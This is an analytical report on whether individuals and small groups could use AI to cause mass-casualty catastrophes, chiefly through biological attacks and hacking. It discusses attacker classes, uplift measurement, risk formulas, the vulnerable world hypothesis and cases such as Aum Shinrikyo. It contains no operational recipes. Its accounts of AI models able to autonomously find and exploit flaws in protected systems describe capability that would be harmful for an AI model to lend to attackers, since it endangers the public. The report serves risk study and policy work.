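# Can people with few resources cause a catastrophe using AI?

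## What counts as a limited actor, a catastrophe and help from AI?

Researchers in AI safety, biosecurity and computer security study whether individuals and small groups could use artificial intelligence (AI) to cause harm on a very large scale. General-purpose AI models can explain technical subjects, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. The worry is that they could let a person with little money or training do things that, until now, only governments and teams of experts could do. Most of the research concerns biological attacks and hacking, because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker stops working, and hostile software costs almost nothing to copy.

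Experts disagree about how large the danger is, and much of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms. "Terrorists" can mean one angry student or a wealthy sect with its own laboratories. "Catastrophe" can mean ten thousand deaths or human extinction. The claim that AI helps an attacker has no clear meaning until someone states what the attacker would have used instead.

### The actors

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sorts possible attackers into five classes by training, facilities and budget. Righetti, who works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, designed the scale for biological attacks, but little in it apart from the laboratories is specific to biology.

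| Actor | People and facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | One to five people, none with more than an undergraduate degree; a basic set-up at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | One to five people with relevant doctorates; perhaps access to a university facility | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates; a moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million to $100 million |
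| Moderately capable group | More than tens of people with relevant doctorates; purpose-built facilities; plausibly ties to a state | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team with state-of-the-art facilities; probably ties to a state | $100 million to $10 billion |

A limited actor is a person or group without a state's money, staff or facilities, which covers roughly the first three rows. Budget alone is a poor way to tell limited actors from states, because a group can spend about as much on weapons as some governments have. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out sarin attacks in 1995, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, by an estimate that Righetti cites. South Africa and Iraq are listed as spending about $30 million and $80 million on their biological programmes.

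The first two rows have the same budget and differ only in training. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to equip themselves, and puts the figure for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at about 20 million. Most of the people AI could newly equip are therefore near the bottom of the scale.

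The usual labels for limited actors can mislead. Righetti's "lone wolf" can be a group of up to five people if no state or terrorist organisation directs it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines a "novice" in its safety rules as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so neither term describes a random member of the public.

### The harm

The scale of harm also needs defining, and different authors set different thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which models need special safeguards, defines "severe harm". *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines the devastation of civilisation and, separately, an even worse outcome.

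| Level of harm | Where the line falls |
|---|---|
| Mass-casualty attack | No agreed number; anything from dozens of deaths to thousands |
| Severe harm (OpenAI) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Epidemic (Righetti) | More than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people |
| Devastation of civilisation (Bostrom) | Death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade |
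| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers |

In this report, "catastrophe" without further qualification means at least tens of thousands of deaths, or about $100 billion of damage. This is close to Righetti's threshold and far below Bostrom's, which is 15 per cent of the world's population. That is about 1.2 billion people, more than a hundred thousand times Righetti's threshold. The 2009 swine flu and COVID-19 both count as epidemics under Righetti's definition, but COVID-19 came nowhere near the devastation of civilisation.

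The two halves of OpenAI's definition do not match. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or some $8 million a death. At that rate, "hundreds of billions" of dollars corresponds to tens of thousands of deaths, but the other half of the definition requires only thousands of people dead or gravely injured. (Righetti gives the company's threshold as $100 billion, which is lower than OpenAI's own wording.) The definition may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was building. In November, OpenAI still assessed models against the framework's two danger levels, High and Critical, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

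Catastrophes vary so much in size that two people can argue about the risk without contradicting each other. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people, working for a year, could build one small nuclear bomb. He thinks this "might not quite rise to the level of a civilizational vulnerability", since most cities would probably survive. But one such bomb in a city centre could still be a catastrophe by ordinary standards. Someone can therefore doubt that a handful of people could bring down civilisation and still think they could kill fifty thousand. Similarly, a company can restrict a model because it might contribute to thousands of deaths without claiming that it could cause human extinction.

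The choice of actor matters in the same way. Righetti chose to study lone wolves partly because they are the least able attackers today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. The figures leave out states and well-funded groups, so Righetti suggests reading them as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. A critic who finds the home-laboratory scenario far-fetched may not object to a scenario about thirty trained biologists.

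### Help, compared with what?

Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with the internet and other existing tools. A model can output alarming facts and provide no uplift if the same facts are in a library and the attacker is held back by something other than not knowing them.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure uplift as a ratio:

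U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A value of 1 means that the AI adds nothing, and a value of 5 means that people do five times as well with it. Every experiment is meant to have three conditions: some participants use search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools, others use the AI model, and the model attempts the task by itself. The last condition shows whether the people contributed anything or only passed on an answer the model could have produced unaided. The task has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, so there is always some doubt about how far the result carries over.

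The ratio can mislead when nobody succeeds without AI, because the denominator is then zero and the uplift is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as a sign that AI has turned someone incapable into a threat, and that the case deserves the closest scrutiny. But an experiment often records no successes just because its sample is small. If 2% of beginners could manage a task with ordinary tools, a comparison group of thirty would still contain no successes more than half the time.

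A ratio also doesn't show how many people are affected. Going from one success in ten thousand to one in a thousand is a tenfold uplift, while going from 20% to 40% is only twofold but adds over two hundred times as many successes per person. Estimating deaths requires the difference in percentage points and the size of the group. Righetti also uses percentage points to set the alarm level, which is reached if AI raises the share of science graduates in a trial who complete a demanding piece of laboratory work with a virus by ten points.

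The measured help from AI also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots came into general use. With this baseline, a new model gets credit for help that an attacker could now find elsewhere, which overstates the benefit of withholding that model. Another option is to compare each new model with whatever people can already get, including last year's AI. Each model may then add little to the one before, even if the total increase over several models is large. How much AI as a whole has changed since 2021 and how much one release adds are both reasonable questions, but the answers can differ widely, and people often answer one when asked the other.

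### More capable people, or more people who are capable

AI can make an attack more likely or worse in two ways. It can spread known skills, letting more people do what experts can already do, or it can raise the ceiling, letting the most skilled people do what nobody could do before. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gives the standard account of both.

Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, matched each effect with a type of software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, explain existing knowledge and help with practical problems, so they mostly spread known skills, to both states and amateurs. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and help scientists design new proteins or other biological agents, mostly help people who are already sophisticated. Sandbrink feared these tools could eventually lead to diseases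 worse than any in nature. He worried most about the two being combined, because language models could then bring that greater potential for harm within reach of many more people.

Extending what the most capable experts can do does little for a limited actor until the new ability also spreads. But spreading known skills can be enough for a catastrophe by itself if some experts today can already cause one.

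OpenAI's two danger levels for biology follow nearly the same division. A model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It counts as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a human when connected to laboratory equipment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both of its November 2026 models High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

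These ratings describe what the models can do, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases them. Still, the ratings don't fit a simple division in which chatbots spread skills and specialised tools raise the ceiling of harm. In hacking, general-purpose models have reached a level that OpenAI reserves for kinds of threat with "no ready precedent". Sandbrink wrote in 2023 that language models able to do science on their own might later raise the ceiling too.

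### Four factors

A simple product ties the actors, the harm and the help together:

expected harm per year = number of able actors × share who try in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

"Expected" means the average over many years. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people are able to attack, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a successful attack kills a million people. That gives 10,000 expected deaths a year, but about 99 years in 100 would pass without a successful attack, and a million people would die in the remaining one. Ten attacks a year that killed a thousand people each would give the same average, but any government would treat them as a different problem. Righetti's comparison with OpenAI's threshold blurs this difference, because the 12,000 deaths are an annual average, while "severe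 harm" reads more naturally as the size of an actual event.

Righetti's model has six factors, which can be grouped into these four. The number of able actors is the number of people with the right education and money, multiplied by the share who could succeed in the laboratory. The second factor is the share who would set out to cause an epidemic. The third, the chance of success, is the chance of getting through the practical obstacles without being stopped, multiplied by the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. The fourth is the number of deaths per epidemic. Righetti counts the practical obstacles towards the number of able actors instead, which doesn't change the product as long as nobody counts them twice.

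Different kinds of AI help affect different factors. Coaching in laboratory work or programming raises the number of able actors, as would anything that made the work cheaper. Coaching does this most where it replaces tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing or from a mentor. Help with planning raises the chance of success. In Righetti's model, help identifying a more dangerous pathogen also raises that chance, because the release is more likely to take hold. If the pathogen is worse than any known one, as Sandbrink feared, the damage per success also rises.

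Of these factors, researchers know least about the share of people who try, and AI could change that share without making anyone more capable. Sandbrink points out that al-Qaeda began serious work on a biological weapon only after the American government commented publicly on the danger. A chatbot that makes the task look easy could similarly prompt more people to try. Even if most of them failed, more attempts would mean more chances for one to succeed.

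Because the factors multiply, modest help with several of them can raise the expected harm more than great help with one. Tripling two factors, for example, raises it ninefold. But the factors are not independent. Righetti assumes that people with biology doctorates are about ten times as likely to try as science graduates, so adding a million science graduates to the pool of able people would add much less risk than adding a million people with biology doctorates.

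The product also assumes that each person who tries makes roughly one attempt. That is sensible for a biological attack, which takes months of work that few would-be attackers would have the patience to repeat. It suits hacking less well, because an AI agent (a system that carries out a long task by itself using software tools) could let one person make thousands of attempts in the time that one used to take. In that case, the second factor has to count attempts instead of people.

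## How can a few people cause harm far beyond their numbers?

In most violence, the harm grows in proportion to the effort. A gunman has to aim at each victim, and a bomb goes off only once. To kill ten times as many people, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many bullets, bombs or accomplices. Getting them takes money and time, and gives the police more chances to notice.

Records of terrorism mostly fit this pattern. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) analysed attacks by 910 groups between 1968 and 2008. Larger groups killed more people because they attacked more often, and their attacks were no deadlier than those of small groups. Clauset and Gleditsch attribute this to the labour of planning and carrying out each attack, since a group that wants to attack twice as often needs about twice as many people.

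The number of deaths in a single attack is less predictable. It roughly follows a power law, which means that attacks become rarer by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. Deadliness doesn't depend on the size of the group, so a small group's attack is as likely to be very deadly as a large group's. But even the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, well short of a catastrophe. To cause much more harm, a small group needs a way to make the harm grow faster than the work it puts in. It could use something that spreads by itself, exploit a flaw that millions of systems share, or replace people with machines.

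### Harm that spreads by itself

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote, "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many." He feared engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines because making them would take knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials. He thought that individuals and small groups were already close to having this power. Twenty-six years later, none has caused a catastrophe with it, so the warning was at least early. But harm can spread through self-copying, as it does in every epidemic.

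Suppose that each case of a disease infects two other people. One case leads to two, then four, then eight, and the twentieth generation has 2²⁰ cases, or 1,048,576. If a generation takes five days, that is 100 days after the first infection, and the attacker has done nothing since the first day. Starting with ten cases instead of one would bring the millionth case forward by only about 17 days. The number of people each case infects matters far more:

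| People infected by each case | Cases in the twentieth generation |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Usually none; the average outbreak ends after about ten cases in total |
| 1.5 | About 3,300 |
| 2 | About 1 million |
| 3 | About 3.5 billion |

No real epidemic would follow the last row to the end, because the disease would start to run out of people to infect. If each case would infect two people in a population with no immunity, new cases stop increasing once half the population is immune, since each case then infects only one other person on average. The outbreak continues after that because many people are still infectious. In the standard mathematical model, about 80% of the population catches such a disease if nobody does anything about it.

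People respond to outbreaks by staying at home, isolating the sick and developing vaccines. If each case would otherwise infect two people, halving that number is enough to stop the disease. Many outbreaks also end early by chance. If the number of people each case infects varies randomly around an average of two, about one in five chains that start from a single case dies out without any intervention. The share is higher when a few people cause most of the infections.

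Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that the response to an outbreak would come in time. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* points out that a disease spreads on its own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require large numbers of people to organise quickly. If cases double every five days, a response that starts a month late faces 64 times as many. But part of the response can be fast, because people can avoid each other long before there is a vaccine.

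### One flaw in millions of places

A few people who find a flaw in a popular program can use it to attack every copy connected to the internet. Finding the flaw may take a skilled team months, but they only have to do it once, and attacking ten million machines then takes little more human effort than attacking ten. If they use a computer worm, the attack also spreads by itself, because each infected machine attacks others.

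Fixes are as easy to copy as attacks. A software company can send one fix to every customer, and the attack stops working wherever people install it. The number of machines affected is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. Joy thought in 2000 that a program copying itself out of control would at worst disable a machine or a network. Far more of ordinary life depends on networks now, but Amodei also considers cyberattacks much less likely than biological attacks to kill people.

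### Machines in place of people

Clauset and Gleditsch noted in 2009 that a group able to automate its attacks could carry out any number of them without adding members. They doubted that this would happen even with computer attacks, which they expected to need less labour than physical ones. AI agents make that doubt harder to sustain, now that OpenAI rates its best models as able to hack well-protected systems without human help.

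Machines also remove a moral limit. Amodei observes that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that people will refuse some of them. A swarm of AI-controlled armed drones would not have that limit. Amodei worries mainly about governments using such swarms, but the point applies to small groups as well. A plot can collapse because one member refuses to go on or talks to the police, and a machine does neither unless someone has designed it to.

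For a limited actor, this is probably the weakest of the three mechanisms. Drones and computing time cost money, and ten times as many machines cost roughly ten times as much. Harm still grows in proportion to effort, but the attacker needs more money instead of more recruits, which would help a wealthy sect much more than an angry student.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument that small groups could bring down civilisation is Bostrom's, which begins with a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb requires material that is very difficult and expensive to produce, which is why only states have ever built one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two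 sheets of glass.

Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea. To persuade them not to publish, he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret further. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the physicists who lost their jobs would have guessed the reason. Once the secret was out, anyone with a grievance, a ransom demand or a delusion could have destroyed a city. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live under a brutal police state that confiscates glass and batteries. In his pessimistic one, rival factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

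Each bomb in this story still needs someone to set it off, and the damage grows in proportion to the number of people who do. Civilisation falls because hundreds of people would each destroy a city.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, and Bostrom thinks this was luck, since nobody was being especially careful. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

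That is roughly the condition of the world today, and Bostrom defines it by three features. States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Countries can't reliably solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Most people care a good deal about their own interests, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

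The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive each one has to be for the hypothesis to hold. Easily made bombs that could each destroy a city would be enough because there would be so many of them. Bostrom also imagines a disease that five semi-skilled people could create in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. He expects that civilisation would then last only a few years. One group would be enough because the disease would spread by itself, whereas causing similar harm with bombs would take the hundreds of bombers.

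Bostrom considers four ways to prevent such harm. The first, stopping technological progress, is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster, although slowing the most dangerous research could buy time. The second, changing people's motives, would have to work on almost everyone. The other two are much stronger policing and much stronger global governance, and against small groups, policing is mainly what matters. Threatening punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, so the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom illustrates this with a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyzes the recordings. If the system cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world output.

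He doesn't recommend building this now. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Does such a technology exist?

The physicist Michael Nielsen calls cheap, simple and enormously destructive technologies "recipes for ruin". His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which people are extremely unlikely to find such technologies. In his experience, many technology enthusiasts take the friendly world for granted.

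To show how a recipe for ruin could go unsuspected, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to strip the oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could set the surface of the planet alight. Nielsen checked the chemistry only roughly, and the example isn't evidence that such a recipe exists on Earth.

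People who understand what they are looking for can search for it directly, whereas chance tries only a tiny fraction of the ways matter can be arranged. This is Nielsen's answer to the objection that if a catastrophe were so easy to cause, it would already have happened by accident at some point in the Earth's history. High cost also does not always reflect a law of nature. The energy in a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

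Nielsen came to think that whether such recipes exist depends on the surroundings as well as on the laws of physics and the current state of technology, which he had at first thought settled the question. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already recognise it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings. A technology could therefore be a black ball in one century and a manageable problem in the next, and people can influence which it is. This also makes the hypothesis very hard to test, because it concerns every technology that might ever exist and the defences around it.

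In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that governments can identify the most dangerous ones and steer research away before anyone invents them. Such a map might help where the danger grows out of known science. It would help less on Nielsen's planet, where nobody could map fire without working out the chemistry that makes it possible. Nielsen compares such technologies to demons in folk tales, which a person can summon just by saying their true name. The map would also guide anyone looking for a weapon.

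The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive over time, as Bostrom fears. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post with the same title as Bostrom's essay, Hanson writes that he has yet to see a data series that shows this trend, whether for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of lethality. Per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as an assault rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

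Kelly's claim is too strong, since one pilot can now crash an airliner with hundreds of people on board. But the rest of Hanson's case is reasonable, and the terrorism data support it. According to Clauset and Gleditsch, the power law in attack sizes held for forty years, through large political changes and the spread of suicide attacks. This is good evidence against a steady rise in the danger from small groups. It is much weaker evidence against the sudden jump Bostrom has in mind, just as a chart of the largest explosions up to 1944 would not have shown that the Hiroshima bomb was coming.

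Hanson's second objection doesn't depend on trends. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he fears that policy built around extreme scenarios will go wrong in the same way. Other extreme scenarios point the opposite way, including ones in which a powerful world government is itself the disaster, and Bostrom says almost nothing about them in his essay.

### Many people with a tiny chance each

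Bostrom's argument depends on large numbers, since even a very rare motive will turn up somewhere if enough people have the means to act on it. The arithmetic is short. Let N be the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, and let p be the chance that any one of them tries and succeeds in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − p. If they all act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is therefore

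yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When Np is small, this is very nearly Np. If 100,000 people are able and each has a one-in-ten-million chance, the yearly risk is about 1%. With the same p, the number of able people makes an enormous difference:

| Able people (N) | Yearly risk | Even chance of a catastrophe within |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 6,900 years |
| 100,000 | 1% | 69 years |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 7 years |
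| 10 million | 63% | 8 months |

AI could move the world down this table by spreading known skills. How far it does so depends on whether the people who gain those skills are as dangerous as the people who already had them. Amodei argues that they are more dangerous. Someone who can make a biological weapon today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the people who most want to kill strangers tend to lack the discipline to acquire the skill. If so, few people now have both the ability and the motive, and AI would give the ability to people who already have the motive. Righetti assumes nearly the opposite, that biologists are about ten times as likely to try as science graduates.

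The estimated risk depends heavily on how likely science graduates are to try to cause harm, compared with biologists. Righetti gives figures of 150,000 suitable biologists and 20 million science graduates. If AI made every graduate as capable as the biologists, the risk would rise about 14-fold on Righetti's assumption about that likelihood. It would rise more than 130-fold if graduates were just as likely to try as biologists, and more than 1,300-fold if they were ten times as likely. These figures are all too high, because no AI system would equip every graduate, but they differ only because each uses a different guess about motives.

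Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that few violent people would actually use such help. A biological attack could infect the attacker, wouldn't appeal to people with military fantasies, and takes months of patience. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people are able to carry one out. But he considers this flimsy protection, because even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". The objection is a reason to think that p in the formula is small, but he replies that N could be very large.

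### From yearly risk to the lifetime of civilisations

People have used the same reasoning to suggest why nobody has found signs of life elsewhere in the galaxy. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, suggested that every species that learns to build rockets soon learns to redesign its own germs, and that some individual then uses this knowledge to kill everyone. Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled the idea with two parameters, one for a civilisation's biotechnology and one for its psychology and society, which correspond roughly to N and p. In this model, the civilisation's lifetime must be less than 1 divided by the product of the two parameters. If the product were 0.01 a year, the lifetime would be less than 100 years.

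Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate the first parameter. Even with optimistic values for the second, the model put the median survival time of human civilisation at decades to centuries. It also implies that hardly any civilisation lasts long, which would be enough to explain why we see no signs of others in space. Half survive one median lifetime, a quarter survive two, and only about one in 10²⁴ survives eighty.

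These results are only as reliable as the two parameters, and nobody has measured the second. History doesn't narrow it down much. If the yearly risk had been 10% for the past thirty years, the chance of getting through them unharmed would have been only about 4%, so a risk that high looks unlikely. But at 1% a year the chance would have been 74%, and at 0.01% it would have been almost certain. Publishing papers on biotechnology also doesn't show that someone could end civilisation. If no achievable disease could do that, the risk from this source is zero however many biologists there are. The explanation for why we see no alien civilisations also requires some member of every alien species to want to destroy everyone, although Nielsen notes that it isn't clear what "diverse motivations" would mean for creatures very unlike humans.

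### Are the attackers independent?

The formula wrongly treats each person's success or failure as unrelated to everyone else's. These people may read the same publications, need the same equipment and use the same AI models. If a method works for one of them, it will probably work for others, and if it has a hidden defect, everyone who uses it will fail.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that no method available to limited actors works, and a 10% chance that one does and p is one in a million. The average value of p is still one in ten million. With 100,000 able people, the risk in the first year hardly changes, at just under 1%. Over a century, however, the risk is only about 10%, compared with 63% if the actors are independent. But a single success would prove that the method works, raising the next year's risk to nearly 10%.

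This seriously weakens Sotos's conclusion about the galaxy. If nine civilisations in ten live in a world where no such method works, those nine are safe from this danger indefinitely, and we should see signs of other civilisations. It matters less for estimating next year's risk, because the expected number of successful attacks is still Np.

Attackers also influence each other. Bostrom expects that after one city had been destroyed, far more people would think of doing the same. Clauset and Gleditsch found a similar effect on a smaller scale, with groups attacking more often as their attacks accumulated. The median gap between a group's first and second attacks was 124 days, but it fell to 35 days after the twelfth attack and 21 days after the twenty-fifth. They explain this by recruitment, as attacks attract new members who then carry out more attacks. These figures may not apply to loners,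 who have no organisation for others to join, but others could still imitate them. But after a first catastrophe, governments would probably restrict materials and watch people much more closely, which would lower p for everyone still planning an attack.

### Would it help to have fewer people who want to do it?

The formula suggests that reducing the number of people who would try is another form of protection. Ćirković argues that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual too much as a given, and that we can ask what puts people in it. His own answer is totalitarianism. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He therefore recommends deradicalisation programmes and resistance to totalitarian movements.

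A novel is weak evidence for a claim about who becomes an attacker, and Ćirković doesn't count any real attackers. The skilled killers Amodei cites all came from democracies: the Unabomber Theodore Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins and the cult Aum Shinrikyo. But the proposal doesn't depend on this particular cause, because removing anything else that reliably drives people into the residual would help in the same way.

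Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. One attacker might be able to kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these as about equally likely. A thousand people attacking once each could kill 15% of the world's population unless each could kill only a million, and so could five hundred. Halving the number of attackers would prevent this only if there were barely enough of them to begin with.

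This is convincing only if attackers are plentiful. When Np is 0.01, halving the number of people who would try cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% and lengthens the average wait for a catastrophe from 100 years to 200. When Np is 10, the same change only lowers the yearly risk from 99.995% to 99.3%. Hardly anyone attempts such attacks today, so the present looks much more like the first case, and Ćirković's approach would help more now than Bostrom's estimate suggests. It can't bring the risk to zero, and Ćirković claims only that it would gain time.

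He also worries that Bostrom's remedy could make the problem worse. Constant surveillance might drift towards totalitarianism and turn more people against society. If it stopped half of all plots but tripled the number of plotters, the risk would rise by half.

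## Why has no violent group caused a catastrophe so far?

Very few groups have tried to kill tens of thousands of people, and having more money did not make them deadlier. Aum Shinrikyo's $60 million weapons programme killed about 20 people. Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, carried out with knives and hijacked airliners, cost less than a hundredth as much and killed almost 3,000.

| Attack or programme | Cost | Deaths |
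|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's weapons, 1990–1995 | About $60 million | About 20, all from chemical attacks |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Unknown | 5 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | $400,000 to $500,000 | 2,977 |
| South Africa's biological programme | About $30 million | No known mass attack |
| Iraq's biological programme | About $80 million | No known attack |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | About $2 billion at the time | 100,000 to 200,000 at Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

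The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, estimated the cost of September 11, and Righetti cites the figures for Aum, South Africa and Iraq. Aum spent about $3 million for each death, and al-Qaeda about $150. The Manhattan Project did produce a weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale, the atomic bomb, but it cost more than thirty times as much as Aum's programme even before adjusting for inflation.

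The September 11 attacks came close to being a catastrophe in financial terms. In 2002 New York City's comptroller estimated that they cost the city alone between $83 billion and $95 billion, just under the $100 billion threshold. What remains to be explained is mainly why no violent group has killed enough people to count as a catastrophe.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum is the best-documented case because some members who made its weapons later talked to researchers from prison. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) used those interviews in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study of how the cult developed its weapons. Aum had most of what people assume terrorists lack: about 10,000 followers in Japan, its own land and companies, members with science degrees, and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who preached that the end of the world was near. The police left it alone for years, partly because they were wary of investigating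 a registered religion.

Its biological programme still failed. Members spread what they thought were deadly germs or toxins around Tokyo several times, but apparently nobody fell ill. In 1993 they sprayed bacteria from the roof of their own building, and neighbours complained about the smell. The bacteria were a strain that vets use in animal vaccines.

The chemical programme worked better. A trained organic chemist ran it, whereas the head of the biological programme had studied viruses and was trying to make weapons from bacteria. Danzig and colleagues also blame the way Asahara ran the cult. He gave projects to people he trusted and moved on quickly when something disappointed him. His followers' obedience made it easy to start a weapons programme, but they were reluctant to bring him bad news, so problems were hard to correct.

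In March 1995 Aum learned that the police were about to raid its compounds. Members hastily made a small batch of sarin and released it by a crude method on five Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died, a fourteenth died in 2020, and thousands went to hospital. Police pressure brought the attack forward but probably made it much smaller, since Aum had been building a plant to make sarin in bulk. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most but not all chambers are empty.

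### The anthrax letters and al-Qaeda

The person who sent the anthrax letters had the skill that Aum lacked. The FBI concluded that it was Bruce Ivins, who worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory and killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle who sent them. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the people in the world best placed to carry out a biological attack, and he killed five people. Some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

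Al-Qaeda had the motive to cause a catastrophe but lacked the skill. Its leaders took an interest in biological and chemical weapons in the late 1990s, but one early plan reportedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for them. They recruited a few people with scientific training, and the American invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 cut the work short. The plan that succeeded, September 11, needed no new science. It combined hijacking with suicide attacks, both of which terrorists already knew well, as Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS.

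### What held them back?

Lack of skill explains part of this record, but states with plenty of scientists have failed too. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared Aum with the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programmes. She found that success depended heavily on management, because scientists had to work together for years, share their mistakes and pass on tacit knowledge. Secrecy makes this harder, because staff who are kept apart to prevent leaks cannot help one another.

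A large state can partly overcome this problem by lying to its staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who used the company's Claude models for harmful purposes, says that the Soviet biological programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A cell of five people can't deceive its members this way, though it has far fewer people to manage.

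There have also been few attempts. Aum and al-Qaeda are the clearest cases of groups that worked for years on weapons of this kind. If each had had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still have been about a 50% chance that both failed. Two failures are therefore weak evidence that such attacks are very difficult.

Byman and Subrahmanian give two reasons why so few groups have tried to cause a catastrophe. Most groups want political change and have supporters they don't want to kill, which makes an epidemic a poor weapon for them. These groups are also cautious about new methods. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes money and embarrasses the group, and testing it gives the police more chances to notice. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

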